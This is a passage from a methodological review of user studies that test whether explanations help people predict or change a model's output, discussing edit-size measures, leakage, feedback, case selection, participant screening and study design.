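A common measure of edits to text is word edit distance, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the original makes long and short texts comparable. This measure ignores meaning. Changing "The staff were friendly" to "The staff were not friendly" is a distance of 1. Changing "My husband and I enjoyed our stay" to "We enjoyed our stay" is a distance of 4, though the meaning is nearly the same. A limit on word changes therefore can't replace a rule against changing the meaning, such as the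 one Arora and colleagues used.

Hase and Bansal built one of their explanations using a mixed measure of how much two inputs differ. It adds the number of differing words or attributes to the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs. This captures some of the meaning, but only as the network represents it, so a participant cannot judge how large an edit is.

### Equal accuracy with different edits

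Rawshan and colleagues added "Make large changes only if necessary" to their "just enough" instruction. Their accuracy formula does not account for the size of the changes, but they reported the average size separately.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), people who edited images of handwritten digits made significantly smaller changes when the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit than when they gave no specific instructions. That comparison concerned the size of the edits, not how often the edits flipped a model's output.

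Suppose Nadia and Owen edit the same three refused applicants. Nadia knows the bank's rule and raises each applicant's income by the smallest amount that gets them approved. Owen always sets income to 10.

| Applicant | Nadia's edit | Size | Owen's edit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* = 3, *D* = 4, *H* = 2 | Income to 5 | 0.2 | Income to 10 | 0.7 |
| *I* = 2, *D* = 3, *H* = 0 | Income to 6 | 0.4 | Income to 10 | 0.8 |
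| *I* = 0, *D* = 9, *H* = 0 | Income to 9 | 0.9 | Income to 10 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.83 |

Both have an accuracy of 100%. Researchers could deal with this in at least three ways.

The simplest option is to report edit size beside accuracy, which keeps all the information and lets readers decide how much size matters. Edit size means little by itself, since a participant who changes nothing has an edit size of 0. It also varies by case, and even Nadia had to make a change of 0.9 for the third applicant. Subtracting the smallest successful edit for each case helps account for this variation. Nadia's average excess is then 0 and Owen's is 0.33.

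Another option is to count an edit as a success only if it flips the model's prediction and its size is within a set margin of the smallest successful edit. With a margin of 0.1, Nadia still scores 100%, but Owen succeeds only on the third applicant and scores 33%. With a margin of 0.5, he scores 100% again. The researcher also has to decide where to look for the smallest edit. Searching across all attributes tests whether people pick the most effective one, while searching only within the attribute the participant chose tests only whether they get the amount right. For example, lowering the first applicant's debt to 0 is the smallest debt edit that works, but it is 0.2 larger than the smallest successful income edit. Neither version is practical for text, because nobody can search every possible edit for the smallest.

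Limiting the slider is easy for participants to understand, but it doesn't solve the problem that Nadia and Owen illustrate. If nobody can move an attribute by more than five points, Owen raises income by five each time. He and Nadia both succeed with the first two applicants, and nobody can succeed with the third. In a model like this one, where more income always helps, raising it by the full five points works at least as often as any smaller increase.

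Limiting the size of edits better tests whether people choose the right attribute. Without a limit, participants can get the first applicant approved by changing income, debt or credit history. If they can move an attribute by at most three points, only income works, because moving debt or credit history by three points brings the sum to 7, which does not result in approval.

### When a small edit is a bad idea

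Rewarding small edits makes sense if participants can know the model's threshold, but a surrogate explanation shows them only the surrogate's threshold. The tutorial in the wine and mushroom study warned participants that the explanation might not match the model's prediction. Given that warning, it is sensible to move a value some distance past the stated threshold, but a score that rewards small edits discourages this.

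The surrogate "approve if income is at least 4" shows the cost. For the 390 applicants that both it and the bank's model refuse, the table compares a participant who raises income to exactly 4 with a more cautious one who raises it to 6. It adds two versions of the margin rule to plain accuracy:

| What counts as a success | Income to 4 | Income to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit that flips the model | 44% | 78% |
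| Only edits within 0.1 of the smallest successful one | 35% | 35% |
| Only the smallest successful edit | 22% | 15% |

The margin of 0.1 removes the cautious participant's advantage, and the strictest rule turns it into a disadvantage. Many applicants needed an income of only 4 or less, so raising it to 6 counts as excessive, even though the participant could not tell which applicants these were.

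A margin rule is therefore best kept for studies where the explanation gives the model's threshold accurately or participants can see the model's output as they edit. In other studies, it is safer to report edit size alongside accuracy. Large edits could still come from caution or ignorance, and comparing each edit with the surrogate's threshold helps to tell which. A participant who consistently goes two points past that threshold is probably using it, while one who always moves the slider to the end may not be.

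Caution is also reasonable in real life, because circumstances can change between an applicant's preparations and the bank's decision. VanNostrand and colleagues tested for this by showing participants an approved application and asking which attribute, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a rejection. In other questions, participants chose which of two changes, if either, was more likely to lead to approval, or predicted the decision on a new application. Participants answered four questions of each type but never made an edit themselves, so the study did not measure counterfactual simulation accuracy in the editing sense.

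One group saw explanations that gave a single value for each attribute, such as an income of $854. The other group saw a range for each attribute, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model was guaranteed to approve anyone whose attributes were all within their ranges. People who saw ranges answered 9.24 of the 12 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. Guessing would give about 4.3 if a prediction counted as correct whenever it was on the right side, so the single values helped little.

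Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the approved one. This can fail because a close application may be on the wrong side of the threshold. A range gives people some idea of how much the values can vary, which they need to know to make a small edit that still leads to approval.

### Edits with a cost outside the model

Upadhyay and colleagues ran a true editing task that measured the burden of an edit by something other than its distance. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression decided whom to accept. Participants could choose up to four courses, each adding one star to a skill. As in counterfactual simulation, a plan succeeded if the model accepted the improved application.

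The researchers chose applications that needed at least three more stars and that only seven combinations of courses could turn into acceptances. There are at most 70 ways to combine up to four courses in four skills, including taking none, so a plan picked at random would succeed about one time in ten.

Participants also had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible and earned a larger bonus for faster plans. The model did not account for the course schedule. In the "misaligned" trials, following the explanation directly took three semesters, although a two-semester plan existed.

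In the first experiment, 100 people saw either a counterfactual explanation, which described one improved application that the model would accept, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. Their plans succeeded 78.5% of the time with the counterfactual explanation and 77.2% with the list, not a significant difference. In the misaligned trials, however, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual explanation and 2.47 with the list. Most people who saw the counterfactual explanation copied its courses, while those who saw the list more often looked for a faster route.

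No measure of edit size based on stars would have revealed this, because two plans that add the same stars can take different amounts of time. A researcher who wants to know whether an edit would be practical has to ask what makes it burdensome for the person and record that burden separately from the size of the edit.

In another of their experiments, with 102 people, the success rate was 88.1% with two counterfactual explanations side by side and 72.3% with the list. Judged by accuracy alone, the two explanations were clearly better, but in the misaligned trials, successful plans took more than half a semester longer with them (2.95 semesters, compared with 2.36 with the list).

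## Explanations, feedback and practice during the task

Most participants in the career-counselling experiment who saw a counterfactual explanation copied the courses in it. Copying is easy when the explanation is in view and much harder from memory, so a researcher running an editing task has to decide whether participants can see the explanation during the test. The researcher also has to decide whether participants see how the model responds to their edits, and how much practice they get.

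Between them, Rawshan and colleagues, who used wine and mushrooms, and Arora and colleagues, who used hotel reviews, cover every combination of visibility and live output:

| | No response from the model | Live output while editing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation visible | Half of the wine and mushroom editing trials | Hotel reviews, training |
| Explanation hidden | The other half of those trials | Hotel reviews, test |

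### Explanations that give away the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the answer to the test question without conveying how the model works. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied it in explanations written in ordinary language. One of the questions is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation of the model's answer is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A participant in a forward simulation test could get the answer from this sentence without learning anything about how the model chose it.

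Leakage is very common. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for one set of questions leak the answer, and about 97% in another. They don't think this makes an explanation bad, but they want to know what else it conveys. They therefore sort the explanations by whether a reader who sees only the explanation, without the question, can name the output. Within each group, they measure how much the explanation improves predictions compared with seeing the question alone:

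adjusted score = ½ (improvement with leaking explanations + improvement with the others)

The equal weights keep explanations that leak from dominating the score just because there are more of them. But if 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 30, so the score will be very noisy. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage may make the correction ineffective.

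A simpler remedy is to show explanations during practice and remove them for the test, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) does with software as the student. This isn't yet standard practice. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a model's output while looking at an explanation of how much each concept contributed to the choice of class. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also shows explanations during the test, but to software.

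In the editing task, an explanation gives away the answer if it reveals a successful edit. If participants read that the bank would have approved the first applicant with an income of 5, they only have to type in 5. Repeating the model's output for the original case does no harm here, because participants already know it.

Researchers can measure how well participants would do by copying the explanation's suggestions if they run those suggestions through the model. If the suggestions flip 90% of cases and participants flip 88%, the result shows that people can follow a suggestion. Researchers could also show participants the explanation for one case and test them on another. The applicant with *I* = 2, *D* = 3 and *H* = 0 needs an income of 6, so a participant who copied the 5 from the first applicant's explanation would fail.

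Showing participants weights or rules is less likely to give them a complete edit, because they have to work out what to change and by how much. Some of that work is only reading and arithmetic, as it was for the students who divided a weighted total by a weight shown on the screen.

### Reading an explanation and remembering it

Removing the explanation before the test prevents people from reading off the answer, but they may then fail because they have forgotten the explanation, even if they understood it. Suppose a participant has practised with the bank's rule and now has to edit an application without seeing the rule. She remembers that income counts double but thinks the sum has to reach 6 instead of 8. She raises the first applicant's income from 3 to 4, and the bank refuses, although she may have understood the rule ten minutes earlier.

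According to Arora and colleagues, participants in Hase and Bansal's study said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the practice examples until the test. A low score in such a test could mean that the explanation was unclear, that it was clear but hard to memorise, or that the practice was too short.

Whether to keep the explanation in view during the test depends on how people will use it. A refused loan applicant can reread the bank's letter while filling in a new application, so a test with the explanation in view is realistic. A loan officer who once attended a training session on the model will have to rely on memory, so a test with the explanation hidden is more realistic.

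Researchers who want to measure both can include both kinds of trial, as Rawshan and colleagues did. Asking participants just before the test to write down what they remember would also help. A participant who writes the wrong threshold, such as "the sum has to reach 6", and edits accordingly has forgotten a number. Someone who writes the correct rule and still raises the applicant's debt remembers the rule but has not applied it correctly.

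### Editing hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues removed the explanations at test to find out what people had learned from them. They used models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are about 60% accurate at this, compared with 87.8% for the study's linear model, which gives each word a weight, and 89.8% for BERT. They chose the task partly because people have few firm ideas about what a fake review looks like, so they can't easily substitute their own beliefs for knowledge of the model.

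The study had 173 participants in seven groups. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. To reduce forgetting, the researchers placed one test review after every two training reviews.

For each review, participants first guessed the model's prediction. They then saw the prediction and the model's confidence in it, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence. The prediction and confidence updated live in both training and test. In training only, most groups also saw live-updating highlights on the words that supposedly mattered to the prediction.

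Edits had to follow the rules described earlier, which kept the guest's experience of the hotel the same. The researchers paid participants $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip.

Two groups worked with the linear model, one without explanations and one with highlights based on the model's own weights (its coefficients). The other five worked with BERT. One had no explanations, and the rest had these:

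- LIME, which Hase and Bansal also tested.
- Integrated gradients, which scores each word by how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the actual review.
- The coefficients of a linear model trained to imitate BERT.
- The same coefficients plus a list of 40 "global cue words", the 20 that the imitation most strongly associates with each class.

| Model | Explanation in training | Flipped in training | Flipped at test | Confidence reduction at test (points) |
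|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Coefficients | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Imitation's coefficients | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Imitation's coefficients and cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Showing people the linear model's coefficients more than quadrupled the share of flips. After the coefficients were removed, the group did almost exactly as well as the group that had never seen them. If the researchers had tested people only with the coefficients in view, they would have reported a large improvement.

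The fair comparison is between groups in the same phase. Everyone edited the same training reviews, but the test reviews differed between five subgroups and may have been easier or harder. The drop from 36.7% to 16.0% is therefore not a measure of forgetting. Similarly, the linear model's group without explanations improved from 8.2% to 15.0%, which could reflect easier reviews as well as practice.

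For BERT, integrated gradients also helped in training but not at test, and LIME helped in neither phase. The cue words helped at test, by an estimated 18.7 percentage points over no explanation (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6).

The cue words were probably easier to remember because the list was the same for every review, while the highlights changed each time. The list also showed people which words to add, whereas highlights can only mark words already there. Participants evidently remembered some of the list, since 18.2% of the words they inserted at test were cue words, slightly more than in training. But the group with the imitation's coefficients alone flipped 21.3%, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, so it's unclear how much the list helped.

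LIME did poorly even though participants seem to have used its highlights. With LIME, 67% of their first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen words at random. This was a higher share than with any other explanation. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation's coefficients.

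In forward simulation, where no explanation had a significant effect, accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5%. Participants guessed before seeing the explanation for each review, so explanations could not have raised these scores by giving away the answer. The imitation's coefficients had the largest estimated benefit, 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 8.8.

### Confidence reduction

The last column of the table measures how much an edit lowers the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

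confidence reduction = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)

Here *p* is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original case. Suppose the model gives a 97% probability that a review is fake. A participant changes "my family" to "we", and the probability drops to 70%. The edit doesn't flip the prediction, so it scores 0 for accuracy, but the confidence reduction is 27 points. Another participant's edit leaves the probability at 97%, so it scores 0 on both measures. Confidence reduction therefore shows that only the first participant found wording that affects the model's output.

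Measuring the reduction in the model's confidence is most useful when flips are rare. With the linear model, the two groups' flip rates in the test phase differed by only one point, but their confidence reductions differed by 3.0 points. Arora and colleagues conclude from this that the coefficients helped people in the test phase.

However, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text gives *p* < .05 for the difference, but the table of estimated effects gives *p* < .1, with a benefit of 2.9 points and an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The interval includes zero, which fits the table's *p*-value better than the text's. Without the cue words, the imitation's coefficients also reach only *p* < .1 at test, for both flips and confidence. Only the group with the cue words clearly did better at test than its comparison group.

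A high average confidence reduction doesn't necessarily mean that many predictions flipped. In this study a trial ended as soon as the prediction flipped, so an edit that lowered the model's confidence from 55% to 48% was a success with a reduction of only 7 points. An edit that lowered it from 97% to 60% on another review was a failure, even though the reduction was 37 points.

Probabilities also compress differences near 0% and 100%. In a logistic regression, such as the study's linear model, lowering the confidence by 0.9 points, from 99.9% to 99%, takes more than five times as large a change in the weighted total as lowering it by 10 points, from 60% to 50%. Edits to cases where the model is extremely confident can therefore look useless even when they change the right thing. One solution is to report the change in the weighted total as well, if the researcher has access to it.

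### How live output turns editing into a search

With an average of 7.5 edits per review, participants in the hotel study didn't need to know in advance which edit would work.

Repeated attempts raise the success rate even when participants edit at random. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of flipping the prediction, at least one of seven edits would flip it in about 30% of reviews (1 − 0.95⁷). For the first loan applicant, a random edit to one attribute succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of three different random edits succeeds 80% of the time. The chance rate for a study with live output therefore has to allow as many attempts as the participants had.

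People also learn from each attempt. Suppose the screen shows that the bank's sum for the first applicant is 4 and that approval requires 8. A participant who knows nothing about the bank raises credit history by one point and sees the sum go up to 5. He puts it back, raises income by one point and sees 6. Now he knows that income is worth more and that another point of income will be enough. He learned this about the model from the sums on the screen, without an explanation.

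If the screen showed only "approve" or "refuse", a participant could drag the income slider until the answer changed. Nearly everyone would get the top score in a task like this, so the study would measure little except patience. Trial and error is harder with text because there are so many possible edits. The groups without explanations flipped the model's prediction for only 8% to 15% of the hotel reviews, despite all their attempts.

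When participants can make repeated attempts, the researcher should also state whether a confidence reduction comes from the best attempt or the last one. The interface in the hotel study displayed the largest reduction so far, and the best of many random attempts will often look like progress.

Live output gives every participant practice, including those who see no explanations. Over 30 reviews, participants in the hotel study saw the model's response to about 225 different texts, so even the group without explanations learned something about how the model behaved. The study therefore compared practice alone with practice plus an explanation, and an explanation could show no benefit because participants had already learned the same things through practice. They got more practice during the test trials, because the model kept responding to their edits.

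Arora and colleagues see this as an advantage because participants can test their ideas about the model. It suits studies of people who can query a system as often as they like, such as users of an online tool. A loan applicant may get only one decision, which is closer to the wine and mushroom study, where participants got no feedback on their edits.

### Practice in the Alien Zoo

In the Alien Zoo, practice and testing are the same activity. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model predicts how much a pack of aliens will grow or shrink on that diet. After every second round, the screen lists the last two choices and their results. Players in the explanation group also see, for each choice, a slightly different one that would have led to a better result.

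*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* describes the game as a variant of counterfactual simulation. Players repeatedly change an input to change the output, so the game resembles an editing task with feedback after every attempt, although it has no fixed case to edit and no class to flip.

In its first experiment, with 39 players in the analysis, growth depended on three of the plants. No player without explanations ended with more than the minimum of two aliens. Players with explanations did better, but the difference became significant only in round 9. In a simpler version with 43 players, growth depended on two plants, and the difference was significant from round 5 onwards. If the experiments had stopped after four rounds, neither would have shown a significant benefit.

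The players without explanations in the harder version may have had too few successes to learn from. Growth depended on the amount of one plant, but only if the amounts of two others were right, as they are in 12% of the possible diets. In the simpler version, the amount of only one other plant had to be right, as it is in 29%. Feedback rules out very little when players almost always fail and there are 16,807 possible diets.

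In a related experiment, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation. One group saw the closest diet that would have worked better. The other saw only diets that occurred in the model's training data. The researchers expected the second kind to be more helpful, but among the 74 players analysed, the group shown the closest diets did better. The difference was significant only in rounds 11 and 12.

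That group was no better at identifying which plants were relevant. It averaged 2.85 correct judgements out of five, compared with 3.21 in the other group, and random answers would average 2.5. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the difference in game scores.

The game's scoring may exaggerate differences in later rounds. In this experiment, each round multiplied the size of the pack, so a player who found a good diet early would have a growing lead. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, the model instead adds or removes up to ten aliens per round, because multiplication could have let a few people with very large packs dominate the results.

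The pack size depends on when a player learned something as well as on what they know. A player who finds the best diet in round 4 and keeps to it gains 90 aliens from then on, while one who finds it in round 8 gains only 50, even though both know the same diet by round 12. To measure what players know at the end, a researcher could use the pack's growth in the last few rounds instead of its total size.

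### Learning from suggestions or copying them

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, used the same game to test what the feedback should contain. They recruited 161 people and divided them into four groups. After every second round, one group saw choices that would have been better, another saw choices that would have been worse, and a third saw one of each. The fourth group saw only its own past choices.

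Players who learned about better choices did best. They were significantly ahead of the group without explanations from round 4, of the group that learned about worse choices from round 7, and of the mixed group from round 8. Players who learned about worse choices did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that feedback works best when it fits the player's goal of improving. But a player could also grow the pack without learning anything about the plants, by copying a better diet in the next round and then copying any further improvements the software suggests. Nobody would want to copy a worse diet, so feedback showing one is useful only to players who draw a conclusion from it.

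Answers to the final questions suggest that players did more than copy, since those who had seen better choices correctly identified more of the relevant and irrelevant plants than those who had seen worse ones (6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.2). But the group without explanations averaged 6.7. The researchers excluded anyone who answered "I do not know", which probably removed many of the least knowledgeable players from that group.

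Copying could also explain a disagreement between studies. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* contrasts its positive result with the finding by Lim and colleagues that "what if" explanations gave people no advantage. In that study, people read one explanation after another and then took a separate test. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* credits its result partly to alternating learning and testing, which may keep people more engaged. That is plausible, but alternation also lets people reuse a suggestion immediately, which a separate test prevents. A few final rounds without suggestions, each with a new starting diet, would help to distinguish the effect of engagement from that of copying.

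In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage people from relying on the suggestions. They changed the game so that a diet either made an alien healthy or didn't, and each leaf used up part of a budget. Players fed three aliens and earned five points for each success. A "Help" button that offered a counterfactual explanation appeared only after a failed attempt, so that everyone had to try first.

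The analysis covers 70 people. One group received suggestions from UFCE, a method that searches for small changes to one, two or three plants within limits set by the player. Another received suggestions from DiCE, which searches for varied changes that stay close to the player's input. A third received no explanations. The UFCE group scored highest, followed by the DiCE group and then the group without explanations. The UFCE and DiCE groups were also better than the third group at identifying the plants that mattered, but they did not differ significantly from each other on that measure.

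UFCE may therefore have raised people's scores more than DiCE without teaching them more about which plants matter. In the paper's description of the game, the software computes a diet, shows it to the player for review and then feeds it to the alien. If the game worked this way, some of the points reflect the quality of the software's diets rather than the player's knowledge.

Offering help only after a failure also means that the players who struggle most see the most explanations, so comparing frequent and infrequent users of the button could make the explanations look harmful. Comparing whole groups, as Suffian and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

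### Giving everyone the same information

When one group can experiment with a model and another can't, the first usually sees more of the model's behaviour. If the first group does better, the reason could be the experimenting or the extra information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in a laboratory study with 64 students in Karlsruhe, reported in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

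The students had 30 minutes to find out how a random forest classified cases with five attributes, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. As often as they liked, the students could select any of ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactual explanations for it. Settings determined which attributes the explanations were likely to change. These settings were fixed for one group, the software varied them at random for another, and the third group adjusted them with sliders.

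Afterwards, without the application, the students said which attributes mattered, predicted the outcome for three new cases, and answered two questions about which of three changes would most likely reverse an outcome. Those last questions are a multiple-choice version of the editing task. Average scores were 7.73 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.67 with random ones and 7.43 with sliders, nowhere near a significant difference. None of the three types of question showed a significant difference either. (The published table gives an average of 2.45 for the two editing questions in one group, which is impossible. It appears to have swapped that row with the one for the three predictions.)

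Students with the sliders selected more cases and generated more explanations than those with fixed settings, but they also reported more frustration and less understanding of the algorithm. Kölmel and colleagues conclude that control had more effect on how much people explored than on what they learned.

The result is not decisive, because scores were high in every group, which left little room for improvement, and with about 21 students per group the study could have missed a moderate effect. The groups had equal access to explanations but may not have seen the same ones, since students with fixed settings generated about one set per case and those with random settings generated considerably more. Because every group saw explanations, the study also can't show how much of the 7.7 points was due to them.

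A stricter editing study would pair participants. One person in each pair would edit cases and see the model's live output, and the other would watch a replay of the same edits and outputs. Both would then take the same editing test, without explanations or feedback. The number of model outputs they had seen could not explain any difference in their scores.

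## Choosing cases and participants and estimating the effect

The choice of cases and participants can change an editing score more than most explanations do. In the loan example, the bank refuses the 515 possible applicants whose sum is below 8 and approves the other 816. An edit that sets one random attribute to a random new value flips a refusal 34% of the time, but an approval only 22% of the time. Two researchers using the same model and editing rules would therefore have chance rates 13 points apart if one picked only refusals and the other only approvals.

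### Which cases to use

Using equal numbers of refusals and approvals brings the chance rate to 28%. It also stops participants from succeeding by making the same change every time. For example, setting income to 10 can't get anyone refused. Rawshan and colleagues similarly took half their cases from each predicted class.

Distance from the decision boundary matters even more. For applicants with a sum of 7, one point short of approval, random edits succeed 56% of the time on average. For applicants with a sum of −2, they succeed 17% of the time, and nearly all of the successful edits are large increases in income. Cases near the boundary therefore test whether people know the direction of an attribute's effect, while distant cases test whether they know which attribute is strongest. A study can include both in fixed proportions and report the results for each separately. If researchers can't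 calculate the distance, they can use the model's confidence as a rough substitute.

The researcher should also consider how often the model is right. The main network that Hase and Bansal used for film reviews was right about 81% of the time. On ordinary cases, a participant who knew nothing about the network but judged every review correctly would score about 81% in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs within each class, which lowers that participant's score to 50%.

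Knowing the true answer can help in the editing task too. If the model is accurate, an edit that makes a review truly negative will usually make the prediction negative as well. But if the model has labelled a scathing review as positive, the participant has to change the prediction for a review that is already negative, and knowing about films helps little with that.

But this balance makes the model's mistakes far more common in the study than in real use. If participants flip 45% of the cases that the model got right and 30% of those it got wrong, the balanced average is 37.5%. If the model is normally right 85% of the time, the average for ordinary cases is 0.85 × 45% + 0.15 × 30%, or about 43%. Reporting both rates lets readers calculate either average.

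Finally, for 37 of the 816 approvals, no single edit flips the model's decision. Removing these cases raises the highest possible accuracy to 100% and spares participants an impossible task. The researcher should identify them by running edits through the model, not by looking for cases that every participant failed. If participants flip 40% of 40 cases and the researcher drops eight that nobody flipped, accuracy rises to 50% even though nobody did better.

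### Choosing cases before seeing any responses

A researcher can avoid such temptations by fixing the list of cases in advance:

1. Set aside cases that the model was not trained on and that participants won't see during practice.
2. Run the permitted edits through the model, record each case's chance rate and remove the cases that no edit can flip.
3. Sort the rest by predicted class, by whether the model was right, and by whether the case is near the boundary or far from it. This gives eight groups.
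4. Draw five cases at random from each group and publish the list of 40, or at least store a dated copy, before recruiting anyone.

The random draw also prevents the researcher from picking cases for which the explanation happens to look good.

Giving everyone the same cases keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison between explanations. Hase and Bansal did this, but note that each extra participant then adds less information. Arora and colleagues instead randomly assigned each participant to one of five cohorts with different test reviews, so that their conclusions didn't depend on a few reviews. Participants in the same cohort saw the same reviews whichever explanation they had, which kept the comparison fair. This is a good design when participants have time for only ten test cases.

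### Prior knowledge and pay

Participants bring beliefs about the subject to the study. The wine and mushroom study made these beliefs harder to use by using the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", so a participant who thinks that strong wine is good wine couldn't tell which type was the good one. However, the attributes kept meaningful names, such as alcohol and "vinegar taint", so participants could have guessed what the types meant after enough feedback. Kölmel and colleagues labelled the attributes A to E, which leaves participants almost no prior knowledge to use. But this also makes the task abstract, and people may reason differently about an abstract puzzle than about a familiar subject such as loans.

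Randomly assigning participants to groups prevents prior knowledge from systematically favouring one explanation. But prior knowledge can still hide an explanation's benefit if participants already know what they would have learned from the explanation.

Pay affects how hard people try. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI. Of these, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and researchers mostly gave no reason for the amounts. Rawshan and colleagues paid a flat £7 for a session that took 51 minutes on average. A participant who repeated one edit and finished in half the time would have earned twice as much per hour. In the hotel study, by contrast, someone who guessed and flipped every review could have earned $9 on top of the basic $20.

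A bonus for each flip encourages participants to think, but also to push every slider to its limit. If the instructions ask for small edits, the bonus should also depend on edit size. In a study without feedback, the researcher has to wait until the end to pay the bonus, since paying it after each trial would reveal which edits had worked.

### What screening does to the result

Rawshan and colleagues excluded the 300 people (47%) who failed a comprehension test and kept the other 340. To pass, participants had to recognise, among other things, that the explanation doesn't always match the AI's decision. The results therefore describe people recruited through the website Prolific who could already understand the interface and the explanation, not everyone who might receive such an explanation.

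Screening could change the estimate a lot. Participants with weights flipped 43.6% of the wine cases. If 47% of the people assigned to weights had failed the test, and they would have flipped only 20%, the average for everyone would have been about 33%. Screening is reasonable if the researcher wants to know what people can do with an explanation they understand. But if the question is whether a bank should send the explanation to all of its customers, the estimate should include the people who couldn't follow it.

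Screening people after assigning them to explanations can also distort the comparison between the explanations. Suppose half of all people are good with numbers and flip 50% of cases with any explanation, while the other half flip 20%. Weights and rules are equally useful, so both groups should average 35%. But if only the numerate half passes a test about weights and everyone passes a test about rules, the weights group will average 50% and the rules group 35%, a 15-point difference that comes entirely from the exclusions.

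Dropping cases for reasons that the treatment could have affected can bias the estimated effect in either direction and by any amount. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) examined 75 experiments from leading political science journals and found that about a quarter had dropped cases in this way.

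Equal failure rates don't solve the problem, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. In the example, half of the rules group might also fail its test, but if those who failed were careless readers with all levels of numeracy, the rules group would still average 35%. Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons with 2,733 people, and the original finding was stronger when they included those who failed the check.

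Researchers can safely exclude people before assigning them to an explanation. Arora and colleagues did this with a short recruitment test that contained no explanations. Hase and Bansal tested whether participants understood their assigned explanation method and excluded two people with low scores. Rawshan and colleagues used separate questions about weights and rules, and report only the total number of people excluded. Some of the difference between weights and rules could come from screening if each group answered only the question about its own explanation, but not if everyone answered both.

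A researcher can test whether participants understand the general interface before assigning them at random, and then analyse everyone who was assigned. After assignment, the researcher can still ask questions about the explanation and report the answers as a result, rather than use them to exclude people.

### The order of the tasks

In the wine and mushroom study, everyone did forward simulation before editing. Rawshan and colleagues chose this order so that people would understand the model before they had to change its output, and they acknowledge that it may have affected the results. Editing scores could have been raised by practice or lowered by tiredness. The study can't separate these effects from the difficulty of editing, which is another reason for caution about its finding that editing is harder than forward simulation.

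The usual solution is to have half the participants edit first. They would know less about the model, so everyone would need the same practice session before either task. The researcher can then compare the two tasks using only each person's first task, and check whether the order made a difference. If the study is only about editing, it is simpler to leave out the forward simulation test.

Showing the cases within a task in a different random order to each participant also prevents some cases from looking hard merely because everyone saw them last, when they were tired.

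### Comparing people with themselves or with others

In a between-participants design, each person works with one explanation or none, and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-participants design, each person works under both conditions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that about 15% of them mixed the two designs.

Testing each person both with and without explanations removes much of the variation due to ability from the comparison. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a within-participants study needs only a quarter as many people as a between-participants study for the same precision. This assumes that each person does as many trials in each condition as a person in the between-participants study does in their single condition.

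The disadvantage is that people can't unlearn an explanation. Everyone in the wine and mushroom study practised with weights, rules or both, so even the editing trials without an explanation on screen don't show how well people would have done if they had never seen one.

Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by first testing people without explanations, but practice may account for some of the improvement. People who were unlucky in the first round will also tend to do better in the second, an effect called regression to the mean. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the groups that improved most had started above or near the average, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain their improvement.

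A control group that does both rounds without an explanation solves both problems. If accuracy rises from 30% to 45% in the group that receives an explanation and from 30% to 38% in the control group, the explanation's estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points.

With only one round, the estimated effect is the explanation group's accuracy minus the control group's. If the groups score 45% and 30%, the estimate is 15 percentage points. The control group needs the same cases, practice, feedback and pay, so that only the explanation differs. Prior knowledge and lucky guesses raise both groups' scores, so they largely cancel out in the subtraction.

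The researcher should calculate a confidence interval for this difference. Deciding which of two explanations is better requires comparing them directly, since they may be too close to tell apart even if one differs significantly from the control and the other doesn't.

### Why 800 responses may be worth only 163

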